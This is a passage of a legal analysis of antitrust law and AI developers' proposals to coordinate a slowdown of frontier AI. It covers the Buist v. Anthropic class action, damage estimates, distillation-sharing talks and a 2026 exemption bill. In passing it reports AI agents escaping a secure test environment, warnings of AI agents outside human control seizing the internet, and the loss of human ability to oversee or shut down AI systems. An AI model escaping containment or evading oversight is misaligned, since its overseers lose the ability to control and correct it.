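A promise to stop training a model would restrict a developer's separate research, and a promise to delay a release would restrict what it sells. The Act excludes both kinds of restriction, with exceptions that do not fit a pause. It would also exclude a limit on the computing power used for training, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested in September 2026 as one subject for coordination. The law firm Holland & Knight examined his proposal and concluded that the Act and similar laws offer only partial protection, and that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output.

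The firm contrasts a joint promise to slow development with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The Act fits the second arrangement much better. Developers could test models together, share the results and then decide separately whether to pause, but none could rely on the others to pause. If they added a binding pause to the testing agreement, a plaintiff would sue over the pause, and a notice describing the tests would not limit the damages.

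Using a common auditor would not avoid this problem. Felstead asks whether such an auditor could qualify as a standards organisation. To do so, it would need the open membership, consensus and appeals that the Act requires, and a private contract to pause would be unlikely to provide them. Even if the auditor qualified, the developers could still owe treble damages.

Felstead proposes amending the Act to cover pauses that respond to specific dangers, if developers agree to them through a transparent process, for a limited time and subject to review. Such a pause would then qualify for single damages and be exempt from the per se rule. But under the Act's version of the rule of reason, courts consider only factors "affecting competition", so unless Congress changed that too, the developers would still have trouble defending the pause on grounds of safety. If their lawyers expected a court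 to condemn it, single damages would not be enough to persuade the developers to take part. In the earlier example of a probably unlawful agreement, each developer's expected cost without trebling was still nearly four times its expected gain.

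## Buist v. Anthropic: the consumer class action over slowing AI development

AI developers who agreed to slow down would probably fall outside the 1984 Act, so customers who sued them could claim treble damages. Four people who pay for chatbots made such a claim on 18 September 2026, six days after Anthropic's chief executive publicly asked his rivals to slow down with him.

### The essay and the replies

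Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he warned that large groups of AI agents outside human control might be only six months from seizing the internet. He proposed a three-step plan, starting with each developer giving independent evaluators permanent access to its work, similar to what an employee has. He also wanted developers to coordinate across the industry and set "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".

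Amodei expected antitrust problems. According to Newsday's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), he wrote that the US government could help by mediating these discussions or at least enabling them. Officials wouldn't have to take part, but they would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

An agency's waiver would not stop subscribers or states from suing, so a company that mainly feared treble damages would need an Act of Congress. Amodei's request fits better with a worry that the talks might be unlawful, or that officials might think so. But he was writing for the public and may not have had this distinction in mind.

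His rivals responded the same day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok chatbot, reposted the proposal within about an hour and wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the first step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and connected it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier.

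On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. The next day OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety coordination for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. Asianet Newsable, relaying a Bloomberg report, said the talks appeared to be about safety cooperation, not a broader agreement to slow or halt development.

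### What the subscribers allege

*Buist v. Anthropic* (No. 3:26-cv-10693) is before the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent all paying U.S. subscribers to those services. They make a single claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act, and ask for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

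According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It cites only press reports and public statements by named executives, not internal documents or confidential witnesses. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes two further allegations about private dealings: that executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed a statement in July acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since then.

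The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence of what the complaint calls consciousness of antitrust risk. They argue that the companies showed they understood the talks to be coordination when they asked for permission, and showed intent when they went ahead without it. They add that nobody has granted a waiver, Congress has passed no exemption, and no agency has ordered the companies to slow down.

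The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow for safety, but they call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, has said that AI could kill us all if private agreements among these companies control its safety. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

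The complaint argues that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous," which nearly restates *Professional Engineers*. This argument is shrewd because the plaintiffs don't have to prove bad faith, and the companies can't win by proving that AI is dangerous.

### The case since September

The companies' responses were due in mid-October. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In the latest reported ruling, a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 16 November). The court had scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

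AI companies have won motions to sever before. In June, *Order granting motions to sever* (2026) split the copyright case *Carreyrou v. Anthropic* into five suits, each against one defendant. Plaintiffs can sue several defendants together only if their claims arise from the same transaction or series of transactions. Companies that each copied books for their own models may have done so separately, but a claim that four companies made an agreement concerns all four by definition. The refusal to sever *Buist* is therefore unsurprising and is little indication of whether the claim has merit.

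SpaceXAI had good reason to seek a separate trial. Lehane named only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as taking part in the private talks, and SpaceXAI would not want the jury deciding its case to hear about those talks. But a separate trial would not have ended its joint liability.

The same companies now face a suit with the opposite aim. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked a California state court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models (Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on California's unfair competition law and claim that the companies are endangering public health. A court order stopping each company would not require the companies to agree on anything. But if they settled by promising one another to pause, the *Buist* plaintiffs would have a written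 version of the agreement they now have to piece together from essays and social media posts.

### Agreement or parallel announcements

Most plaintiffs in conspiracy cases have to infer an agreement from how companies behaved. The *Buist* plaintiffs can quote a proposal and three favourable replies, which is much more than the telephone customers had in *Twombly*.

They can also rely on *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain sent letters to eight film distributors, each naming all eight as recipients, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on rival cinemas. The distributors largely did so. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the plan with one another, but the Supreme Court held that it was enough that each knew of the plan, knew the others had been invited, and went along with it. Amodei's essay invited his rivals just as openly,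 and they replied publicly.

But the distributors had changed their contracts in a way that would have made little sense for any of them alone. The complaint in *Buist* concedes that the alleged agreement has not yet affected any product that subscribers can buy. The executives' public statements also set no rate of progress, starting date or way to check compliance, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking the agreement.

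The replies also differed. Miller (2026) describes the other executives as endorsing "variations" of Amodei's idea. Altman committed OpenAI only to outside evaluators, which a company can admit while still working as fast as it likes. Hassabis endorsed a standards body. Musk wrote three words, and his companies are suing OpenAI under antitrust law over the use of ChatGPT on Apple devices. In October they were still fighting OpenAI's attempt to end that case, according to Koenig (2026), *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case*. The litigation makes an understanding between Musk's companies and OpenAI less likely, although companies can sue each other over one market and collude in another.

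The plaintiffs' best evidence of an agreement may therefore be the private talks. Amodei described a commercial problem, that no developer could afford to slow down alone, and proposed that they all slow down together. If the three companies were already meeting, a judge could reasonably suspect that they had discussed this proposal. Lehane says they discussed safety. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss would have to accept the plaintiffs' version if the facts made it plausible. The companies hold the agendas and messages that could settle the question.

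The request for a waiver adds less to the case than the plaintiffs suggest. A company might ask for one because it hasn't acted yet and doesn't want to break the law by accident. Plaintiffs in a civil section 1 case also don't have to prove that the defendants knew their agreement was unlawful. The request would mainly help show that Amodei meant competitors to coordinate, which he says outright in his essay. The request is weaker evidence against the other companies, which didn't write it, and Altman's reply shows only that OpenAI thought its own plans were lawful.

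The companies can also argue that they were lobbying the government, which the Sherman Act lets competitors do together. Courts can still admit lobbying as evidence of what the companies intended. If this court does, lawyers will have a reason to tell clients not to ask for permission in public, and companies would learn less about what the law allows.

### What kind of restraint

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, they will want the court to apply the per se rule. They say competitors who limit how fast their products improve are limiting output and quality. New capabilities are a large part of what AI companies sell, so an agreement to hold them back is more serious than the German carmakers' agreement on tank size.

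The defendants would reply that they have not agreed on prices, divided up customers or limited how much anyone can use a chatbot. Judge Breyer, of the same court, refused to apply the per se rule even to the carmakers because he was not convinced that their agreement necessarily made cars worse. An AI company could argue that a model released after better testing is a better product, since customers don't want an assistant that deletes their files or breaks into other people's systems. Because that argument concerns what customers want, it has a better chance than a claim that competition is dangerous.

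It suits a testing standard more than a slowdown. Requiring a model to pass certain tests improves the product customers receive, while forbidding it to be much more capable than the last one denies them something they would have bought, however reliable the older model is. The companies would do better to persuade the judge that they agreed only on testing than to defend a limit on the pace of progress.

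Under the rule of reason, the plaintiffs would also have to prove market power. The defendants make four of the best-known chatbots, which helps the plaintiffs' case. But Meta and the Chinese developers are not defendants, and customers could switch to their models if the defendants' models fell behind. An economist could also use those rivals to estimate damages, by comparing how quickly their models and the defendants' improved after September 2026.

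### Injury to subscribers

Subscribers are in a much better position to sue than the farmers who sued over smog, because they buy directly from the companies in the market where competition has allegedly been reduced. If they pay the same price for a worse product because competitors colluded, that is the kind of loss antitrust law exists to prevent.

The plaintiffs have difficulty claiming damages because they sued after six days. Section 4 of the Clayton Act allows damages only for losses that have already happened. New models take months to develop, and the plaintiffs say that the effect on products has yet to appear. They argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release, but a change in incentives doesn't itself cost subscribers money.

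Section 16 of the same Act, by contrast, allows injunctions against threatened losses, so the plaintiffs could lose their damages claim for now and keep their request for an injunction. They could add damages later, since they have four years from an injury to sue over it. Waiting would therefore have done their clients little harm, but a lawyer who files first has a better chance of leading the case, which may explain why they sued so early.

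The subscribers would also have to show that the agreement caused any slowdown. In late September Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its agents had escaped a secure test environment. A company could pause for that reason without agreeing to anything with its rivals. The danger that made coordination attractive also gave each developer a reason to slow down alone, and subscribers can't recover for delays that would have happened without the agreement.

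### Valuing a model that nobody released

The plaintiffs call their loss a quality-adjusted overcharge. They accept that subscription prices didn't rise, but say that subscribers got less for their money than competition would have provided.

The companies' prices are a starting point for valuing the missing improvement, since each company charges more for better access. SuperGrok cost $30 a month in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026), and Claude's most expensive plans cost up to $200, according to Daily Journal's *Anthropic sued over claims about premium AI subscription limits* (2026). But the expensive plans also allow more use, so the price difference reflects more than the value of a better model.

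Facebook users who accused Meta of maintaining a monopoly failed at a similar stage in the same district. Judge James Donato ended their claim before trial in September 2025 because he found "too great an analytical gap" between their expert's opinion and the facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins Summary Judgment in Facebook User Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025). AI subscribers would have better data, because they pay a known price and the companies publish test results for each model, but they would still have to put a value on something that was never sold.

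### Certifying the class

Everyone on the same plan pays the same price, and a slower pace of development would affect them all, which favours a class action. But a programmer may gain a great deal from a more capable model, while someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails may gain nothing, so the defendants would argue that one average loss cannot describe both. They would also cite *Comcast*, because an expert's model has to separate the effect of the agreement from the effect of pauses each company chose for itself.

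A class seeking only an injunction would be easier to certify, because the court could order the companies to stop without working out what each subscriber had lost. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the companies had acted in a way that affected the whole class.

### Arbitration clauses

Many companies require customers to settle disputes individually in private arbitration. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the Supreme Court enforced such a clause against merchants even though proving an antitrust violation would have cost each of them far more than it could recover. A chatbot subscriber would not bother to arbitrate a $36 claim alone, so a clause like this could defeat these claims without any ruling on the agreement to slow AI development.

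SpaceXAI has had trouble enforcing its arbitration clause. On 22 October 2026, Judge Noël Wise of the same court refused to send a SuperGrok subscriber to arbitration in *Rose v. X.AI*, a proposed class action over automatic renewals. According to Bot Mutiny, she found that the notice of the terms on the sign-up page was not conspicuous enough when he created his account in March 2025. The ruling gives the *Buist* plaintiffs a good argument against arbitration, though it doesn't bind their judge, and someone who joined later may have seen a clearer page.

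Even a valid arbitration clause would give SpaceXAI only limited protection, because it binds only Grok subscribers. Someone who subscribes only to Claude never accepted SpaceXAI's terms, and under joint liability can claim from SpaceXAI for a loss on a Claude subscription. If Grok had 5 percent of the subscribers, SpaceXAI could send all of them to arbitration and still face the claims of the other 95 percent.

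Anthropic may not be relying on arbitration. When a Claude subscriber sued it over usage limits, it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its advertising was not misleading, according to Mealey's (*Anthropic*, 2026). A company that argues the merits first can lose its right to arbitrate, so a company with a strong arbitration clause would usually invoke it first.

### The prospects of each side

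The companies' best chance is to win before discovery. They can argue that the complaint treats four executives' opinions as a contract but identifies no terms, that OpenAI's policy chief described the talks as being about safety, and that nobody has lost any money. The last point alone could defeat the damages claim, though perhaps only until a delayed product gives the plaintiffs a loss to claim.

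The subscribers' best chance is a judge who takes Amodei at his word. Amodei proposed that competitors set limits on their progress, said that coordination would protect their commercial position, and asked for a waiver because he thought the antitrust laws prohibited such coordination. His main rivals then said they agreed. A judge could easily find an agreement plausible on those facts, and if discovery then produced a message about postponing a release, the companies would be at serious risk of liability.

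The claim for damages currently looks weak, and the request for an injunction looks somewhat stronger. A court could well find that the companies agreed to work on safety, but not that they agreed to slow AI development.

### What a pacing agreement might cost

Suppose that an agreement did slow progress. Four numbers determine the subscribers' loss before trebling:

D = N × P × T × v

Here N is the number of subscribers, P the price per year, T the number of years and v the share of the subscription's value that each person loses. If 20 million people pay $240 a year and lose 5 percent of the value for one year, D is $240 million, or $720 million after trebling. Each subscriber would have lost $12 and could recover $36.

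The next table keeps the same number of subscribers and price but varies the other two assumptions. All amounts are after trebling.

| Share of value lost | Six months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $72 million | $144 million | $432 million |
| 5 percent | $360 million | $720 million | $2,160 million |
| 20 percent | $1,440 million | $2,880 million | $8,640 million |

A constant loss probably understates the cost of a long slowdown, because the models would fall further behind each year where they would otherwise have been. If the lost value starts at zero and grows by 10 percentage points a year, it averages 5 percent in the first year, 15 percent in the second and 25 percent in the third. The first year still costs $720 million after trebling, but the three years together cost $6,480 million, three times as much as with a constant 5 percent loss.

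If 2 percent of the subscribers paid $200 a month instead of $20, the $720 million would rise to about $850 million. Businesses that build products on these models also buy directly from the developers and could bring their own class action. If they spent three times as much in total as individual subscribers and lost the same share of the value, their claims would bring the total from $720 million to about $2.9 billion. But by the time the class sued, it would have lost only about $4 million before trebling, even if the full 5 percent loss had begun on the day of Amodei's essay.

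Companies this large can afford $720 million. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, or more than $720 million a day. Even the largest figure in the table is about 2.5 percent of that revenue. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, Anthropic's planned public offering could value it at about $1.4 trillion, nearly two thousand times the $720 million.

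Anthropic has already paid more than twice that sum in another class action. In July 2026 a judge gave final approval to its $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had unlawfully acquired (Lieff Cabraser's *Copyright Claimholders’ Class Action Against Anthropic*). The case shows how class certification can frighten even a rich company. After a judge certified a class covering nearly every American author whose work Anthropic had copied, Anthropic's lawyers warned of "potentially business-threatening" damages, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit*. But copyright law sets damages for each work regardless of the author's loss, and the maximum in that case was hundreds of billions of dollars. Antitrust damages, by contrast, are three times the loss that plaintiffs can prove.

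The earlier expression for expected cost gives a similar answer. Suppose a developer has already been sued, will spend $30 million on its defence and has a 5 percent chance of losing at trial. If it lost, it would owe the whole $720 million and $50 million in fees. Its expected cost is $30 million + 5% × $770 million = $68.5 million. With single damages, it would be $44.5 million. Either amount would outweigh an expected gain of $20 million from better safety, but not the $1 billion a company could save by postponing a large training run.

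So damages to individual subscribers can't easily explain why the largest developers would refuse to slow down together, though they could better explain a smaller developer's refusal. A company with 5 percent of the subscribers would owe $36 million for its own share of the trebled loss, but under joint liability it could owe all $720 million. The large companies have more reason to worry about an injunction, claims from business customers and discovery into what their staff have written about the dangers of their models than about these damages.

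### What the suit shows about deterrence

*Buist* shows that executives who talk publicly about coordination can face a treble-damages claim within a week. Lawyers who had warned of this can now point to an example. The filing alone doesn't prove that the claim is worth much, since almost anyone can file a complaint and this one drew on public statements that the plaintiffs could collect for free.

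Ending treble damages might not have prevented the lawsuit. On the assumptions above, a class could still claim $240 million for one year, enough to interest a lawyer who works for a share of the proceeds. The plaintiffs also want an injunction, and the Clayton Act makes a losing defendant pay the plaintiffs' legal fees in injunction cases too.

The executives' behaviour before the suit is evidence against the remedies explanation, because the legal risk did not stop them from talking. All of these companies knew about treble damages and class actions, and Anthropic had recently agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a different kind of class action. Its chief executive still publicly proposed limits on progress. Altman went further, saying that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and Lehane then confirmed that the talks were under way.

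It may have deterred them from something more specific. Amodei asked for a waiver for certain conversations, which suggests he thought the companies could not yet have them without legal risk. None of the executives publicly promised to delay a particular model if the others did the same. Their lawyers may have advised against such a promise, though the executives may have been unwilling to make one anyway.

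The companies' language changed before the suit was filed on 18 September, so the suit cannot have caused the change. On 12 September Amodei was calling for a slower pace and limits on progress. By 15 September Lehane was speaking of working together "to prioritize safety" and saying that this needed no waiver. Lawyers may have suggested the safer wording after reading the first replies. But Lehane was speaking for a different company about talks that had started weeks earlier, so he may only have been describing them accurately.

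There is no public sign that the lawsuit ended the talks. The companies did not immediately comment on it, which is usual for defendants. In mid-November an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News still described some chief executives as supporters of a slowdown. GARM closed within three days of being sued, but the AI companies can easily afford to defend themselves.

If the companies do become quieter, the lawsuit will be only one possible reason. President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware, and this made government help with a slowdown less likely. Companies preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic is, must be careful what they say in public. The non-profits' suit also gives executives reason for caution, because it quotes the companies' own warnings about the technology as grounds for stopping them. Any company that gained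 a clear lead would also have less interest in a slower race.

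## The talks AI developers avoided, and the 2026 bill to protect them

The *Buist* plaintiffs sued over talks that AI companies had held or promised to hold. At the Frontier Model Forum, the non-profit through which the largest developers cooperate on safety, antitrust worries reportedly prevented a conversation about distillation, the copying of a model's abilities from its outputs.

### The conversation that did not happen

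A developer distils a model by sending it many questions and training a new model on the answers. American companies try to stop Chinese developers from doing this, so those developers use false accounts. According to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to look like those of busy customers.

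Companies could spot such campaigns sooner by sharing what they see, such as the networks that suspicious accounts use. They could also share hashed prompts, which are codes that let two companies discover they received the same question without revealing it. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that the necessary information is spread across many companies. He also said that American models had once been 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months.

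But Meserole testified that the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They "have not had a conversation about how to counter it, given existing antitrust concerns," he said in the testimony, quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

This is better evidence of a chill than Congress heard before the 1984 Act or the Antitrust Modernization Commission heard in 2005, because Meserole identified a particular conversation and the companies that avoided it. But in the quoted testimony he mentions only antitrust law, not whether the members feared damages, private suits or an adverse ruling. Accounts of company lawyers' caution are just as general. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say off the record that their lawyers' antitrust worries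 are a central reason they don't collaborate more. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted in 2024 that without guidance or a safe harbor, "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would allow little contact between ordinary employees of rival companies. Schiff's office calls the problem "legal uncertainty".

A lawyer who speaks of antitrust risk may mean the chance of losing, the cost of losing, or both, so the members' conduct is more informative than the term. They were cautious about discussing how to identify distillation and did not discuss how to counter it at all. Treble damages and joint liability apply equally to both subjects, so the difference probably reflects how likely each discussion was to lead to something unlawful. Identifying distillation means exchanging technical data, while countering it might mean agreeing to hold back a model or to refuse certain customers, which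 a court could call a boycott.

Companies might need an agreement to hold back their models. Anthropic at first gave only trusted partners access to a preview of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and the limited release also made the model harder to distil. But if several companies have similar models, a Chinese developer needs access to only one of them. Limited release therefore works against distillation only if all the companies do it, and an agreement to do so would resemble an agreement to limit output.

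Trebling is also a poor explanation for caution about exchanging lists of accounts, because the likely damages are small. Suppose a shared list of suspicious accounts wrongly cut off 2,000 small businesses, and each lost $5,000. Their losses would total $10 million, and trebled damages would be $30 million, which Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft could easily pay. All four belong to the Forum, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. Trebling might deter an agreement to hold back a model, which could affect millions of paying customers.

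Developers may have had reasons besides antitrust law to avoid these talks. Methods of detecting misuse are commercially valuable, and Just Security accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Meserole represents companies that would benefit from legal protection. The Just Security article discloses that its writers had drafted a legislative proposal on the subject through the Law Reform Institute and had advised the bill's sponsors.

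### What outside lawyers advise

Law firms' published advice on pacing agreements mostly concerns whether they are lawful. Holland & Knight warns that no safety justification is likely to save an agreement that a court treats as a bare limit on output. The firm sees less difficulty with the first step in Amodei's plan, because a company can admit independent evaluators without coordinating with anyone. The second step could require companies to agree on checkpoints. For example, if a model could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety tests before continuing. The firm thinks such an agreement would attract antitrust scrutiny and advises companies to involve the government. It lists private litigation as one of many risks, along with trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to shareholders.

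A law firm's article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, gives more practical advice:

- define the joint project narrowly;
- limit exchanges of commercially sensitive information;
- let each company make its own decisions;
- set rules for who may take part and how the group governs itself;
- consider whether the project could shut out other companies.

The article compares sharing vulnerabilities and incident reports to sharing information about cyber threats, which the agencies have approved. It treats discussions of release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation as closer to an antitrust violation. It warns only in its last sentence that "aggressive private litigants" may sue over safety measures that regulators would accept.

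The firms would probably have written more about treble damages if clients were asking mainly about them. But law firms publish such articles partly to attract business, and a lawyer may be franker about money in a private meeting. A lawyer who thinks a court would rule a plan illegal also has little reason to estimate the damages.

### The limits of agency guidance

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, on a plan it is considering. Getting either one often takes months, which is too slow for a researcher who has just found a dangerous flaw that rival models may share. The agencies can also publish a general policy statement. These documents only describe how an agency intends to use its own powers, so subscribers and states can still sue. A judge can disagree with the agency, although, according to the article on Mondaq,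 courts may find its views persuasive.

Guidance can therefore reduce a company's chance of losing without reducing what it would owe if it lost. In the earlier example of five AI developers, if a favourable statement cut the plaintiffs' chance of winning at trial from 5 percent to 3 percent, each developer's expected cost would fall from $48.6 million to about $34.6 million. That is still well above its $20 million gain.

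When companies were reluctant to share information about cyberattacks, the Justice Department and the FTC tried guidance first. In April 2014 they reported that lawyers had warned some companies against exchanging such information with competitors, and announced that they did not believe antitrust law was, or should be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They meant technical information, such as the signatures of malicious software, not prices, customers or plans.

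Twenty months later, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which private organisations do not violate antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, or help one another deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. Just Security takes this as a sign that the agencies' statement had left too much uncertainty, and suggests that the Act clarified the law more than it changed it. The sequence is weaker evidence about damages, because the Act ended antitrust liability for the conduct it covered, changing the rule and removing the damages together, much as the 1984 Act had combined two changes. It also protected companies from liability outside antitrust law.

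In November 2026 the 2015 Act was in force only under a temporary extension due to end in December, and 35 industry groups were asking Congress to renew it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). If it lapsed, researchers could see whether companies shared less threat information, but they could not easily tell which of the lost protections had mattered.

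The agencies had published no similar guidance for AI by mid-November 2026. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, and in 2026 they asked the public whether and how to replace them. RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Council on Strategic Risks were among those that asked for guidance on AI security. In September Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general in charge of the Antitrust Division, said that any leading AI developer with a concern "would get a meeting". By then the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety.

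A bill of October 2026 would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks. It would also bring companies together to discuss cyber defence, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). The guidance could help companies recognise an attack, but technical advice would not by itself stop anyone from suing them.

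### What the bill would permit

On 23 July 2026 Schiff, a Democrat, and the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced a bill modelled on the 2015 Act, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105). It covers six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Iran, North Korea or Russia that significantly threatens national security;
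- substantial help in making or using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of the ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these;
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

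The list includes the dangers Amodei described in his essay but leaves out others, such as job losses and misinformation.

The bill would protect two kinds of cooperation. Organisations could exchange information or assistance in good faith if their only purpose was to deal with a covered risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI if their only purpose was to reduce such risks. Before starting a delay, they would have to send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval.

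These conditions would suit some pacing agreements better than others. If one developer's model failed a test for biological weapons, the group could name that risk and pause work on similar models until safeguards were in place. A general promise to slow down because AI is advancing too fast would be harder to describe in a notice. The bill would do little to help the companies in *Buist* defend an agreement to slow down unless they had given notice beforehand.

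The part of the bill that protects exchanges of information does not permit boycotts, price fixing or exchanges of price or cost information. The Forum's members could share a list of suspicious accounts and each decide what to do, but if they all agreed to block those accounts, a plaintiff could call it a boycott. They might rely instead on the part about delays, since blocking an account limits the use of AI, but they would then have to notify the department first. The bill therefore leaves some doubt about one of the subjects that Meserole said the members had avoided.

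Earlier drafts were less favourable to companies. Representative Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, offered a version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Schiff and Banks filed another in the Senate in July.

| | House amendment, 18 June | Senate amendment, 13 July | Bill, 23 July |
|---|---|---|---|
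| What it protects in a delay | Exchanges of information or assistance to coordinate the delay | The same | Coordinating or making an agreement to delay |
| Who receives notice | Attorney General and FTC | Attorney General | Head of the Antitrust Division |
| What can end the protection | Failure to prove good faith and purpose, or a finding by either agency of bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive acts | The same, with the finding left to the Attorney General | Failure to prove good faith and purpose |

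The last row matters most for damages. The drafts gave no immunity to companies that an official had found to be acting in bad faith. A new Attorney General who disliked an agreement could apparently have exposed its members to treble damages by making such a finding. Under the July bill, the Attorney General would have to go to court. He or she could win an injunction even against companies with honest motives by showing that their conduct was likely to increase the covered risks overall, for example because American developers would pause and Chinese developers would overtake them.

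### Damages and state law under the bill

Companies that met the conditions would owe no antitrust damages, because their conduct would no longer violate antitrust law. The bill expressly preserves private suits over conduct that is not exempt, so if companies failed to meet the conditions, plaintiffs could still claim treble damages, with joint liability and no right of contribution.

The companies would have to prove that, more likely than not, they had acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with a covered risk, with other purposes making up no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did. A plaintiff would look for internal messages showing other motives. An email from a finance director who welcomed a pause because it would save $1 billion in computing costs could ruin the defence, even if the engineers who proposed the pause had cared only about safety.

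Purpose is a question of fact, so a judge could rarely accept this defence before discovery. The universities had the same difficulty with their financial aid exemption. They could also all lose their protection if one of them was not need-blind, whereas an AI company would have to prove only its own good faith and purpose. But the bill refers to an agreement between two or more organisations for an exclusive purpose, so a plaintiff could argue that one member's commercial motive removes everyone's protection.

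In the five-developer example, suppose the bill did not change the chance of a lawsuit, the cost of defence or the settlement. The plaintiffs' chance of winning at trial would then have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent for a developer's expected cost to drop below its $20 million gain. The bill would help much more if the new defence led lawyers to bring fewer cases. If the chance of a lawsuit fell from 25 percent to 10 percent, the expected cost would be about $19.5 million, even with the plaintiffs' chance of winning unchanged.

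Unlike agency guidance, the exemption also reaches state antitrust law. The bill takes its definition of antitrust laws from the 2015 Act, which includes state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones. It adds that state laws count as consistent if they do not conflict. This should cover most state antitrust claims, though lawyers could argue about a state law stricter than the Sherman Act. The definition does not include consumer protection laws, which several states used against the fund managers, so attorneys general could still bring some claims. Enforcers and private plaintiffs outside the United States could also bring claims.

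### The bill in Congress

Reports differed on whether the exemption had made it into the defence bill. Gold's September article was headlined *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), but she opened it by reporting that senators "had secured" the exemption earlier in the year.

The record supports the headline. On 13 July the Senate ordered Schiff and Banks's amendment "to lie on the table", according to the U.S. Congress. The Senate routinely uses that phrase for amendments that members have filed for possible debate, so it doesn't mean the amendment was rejected. The next day a motion to begin debating the defence bill failed, so the Senate had no chance to vote on the amendment. Party leaders may have agreed privately to include it, which would explain Gold's wording.

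The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Latta and eight colleagues introduced the exemption separately the next day as the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (H.R. 9914, 2026), which suggests that the defence bill did not already contain it. The House sent H.R. 9914 to its Judiciary Committee, which had earlier investigated GARM for collusion.

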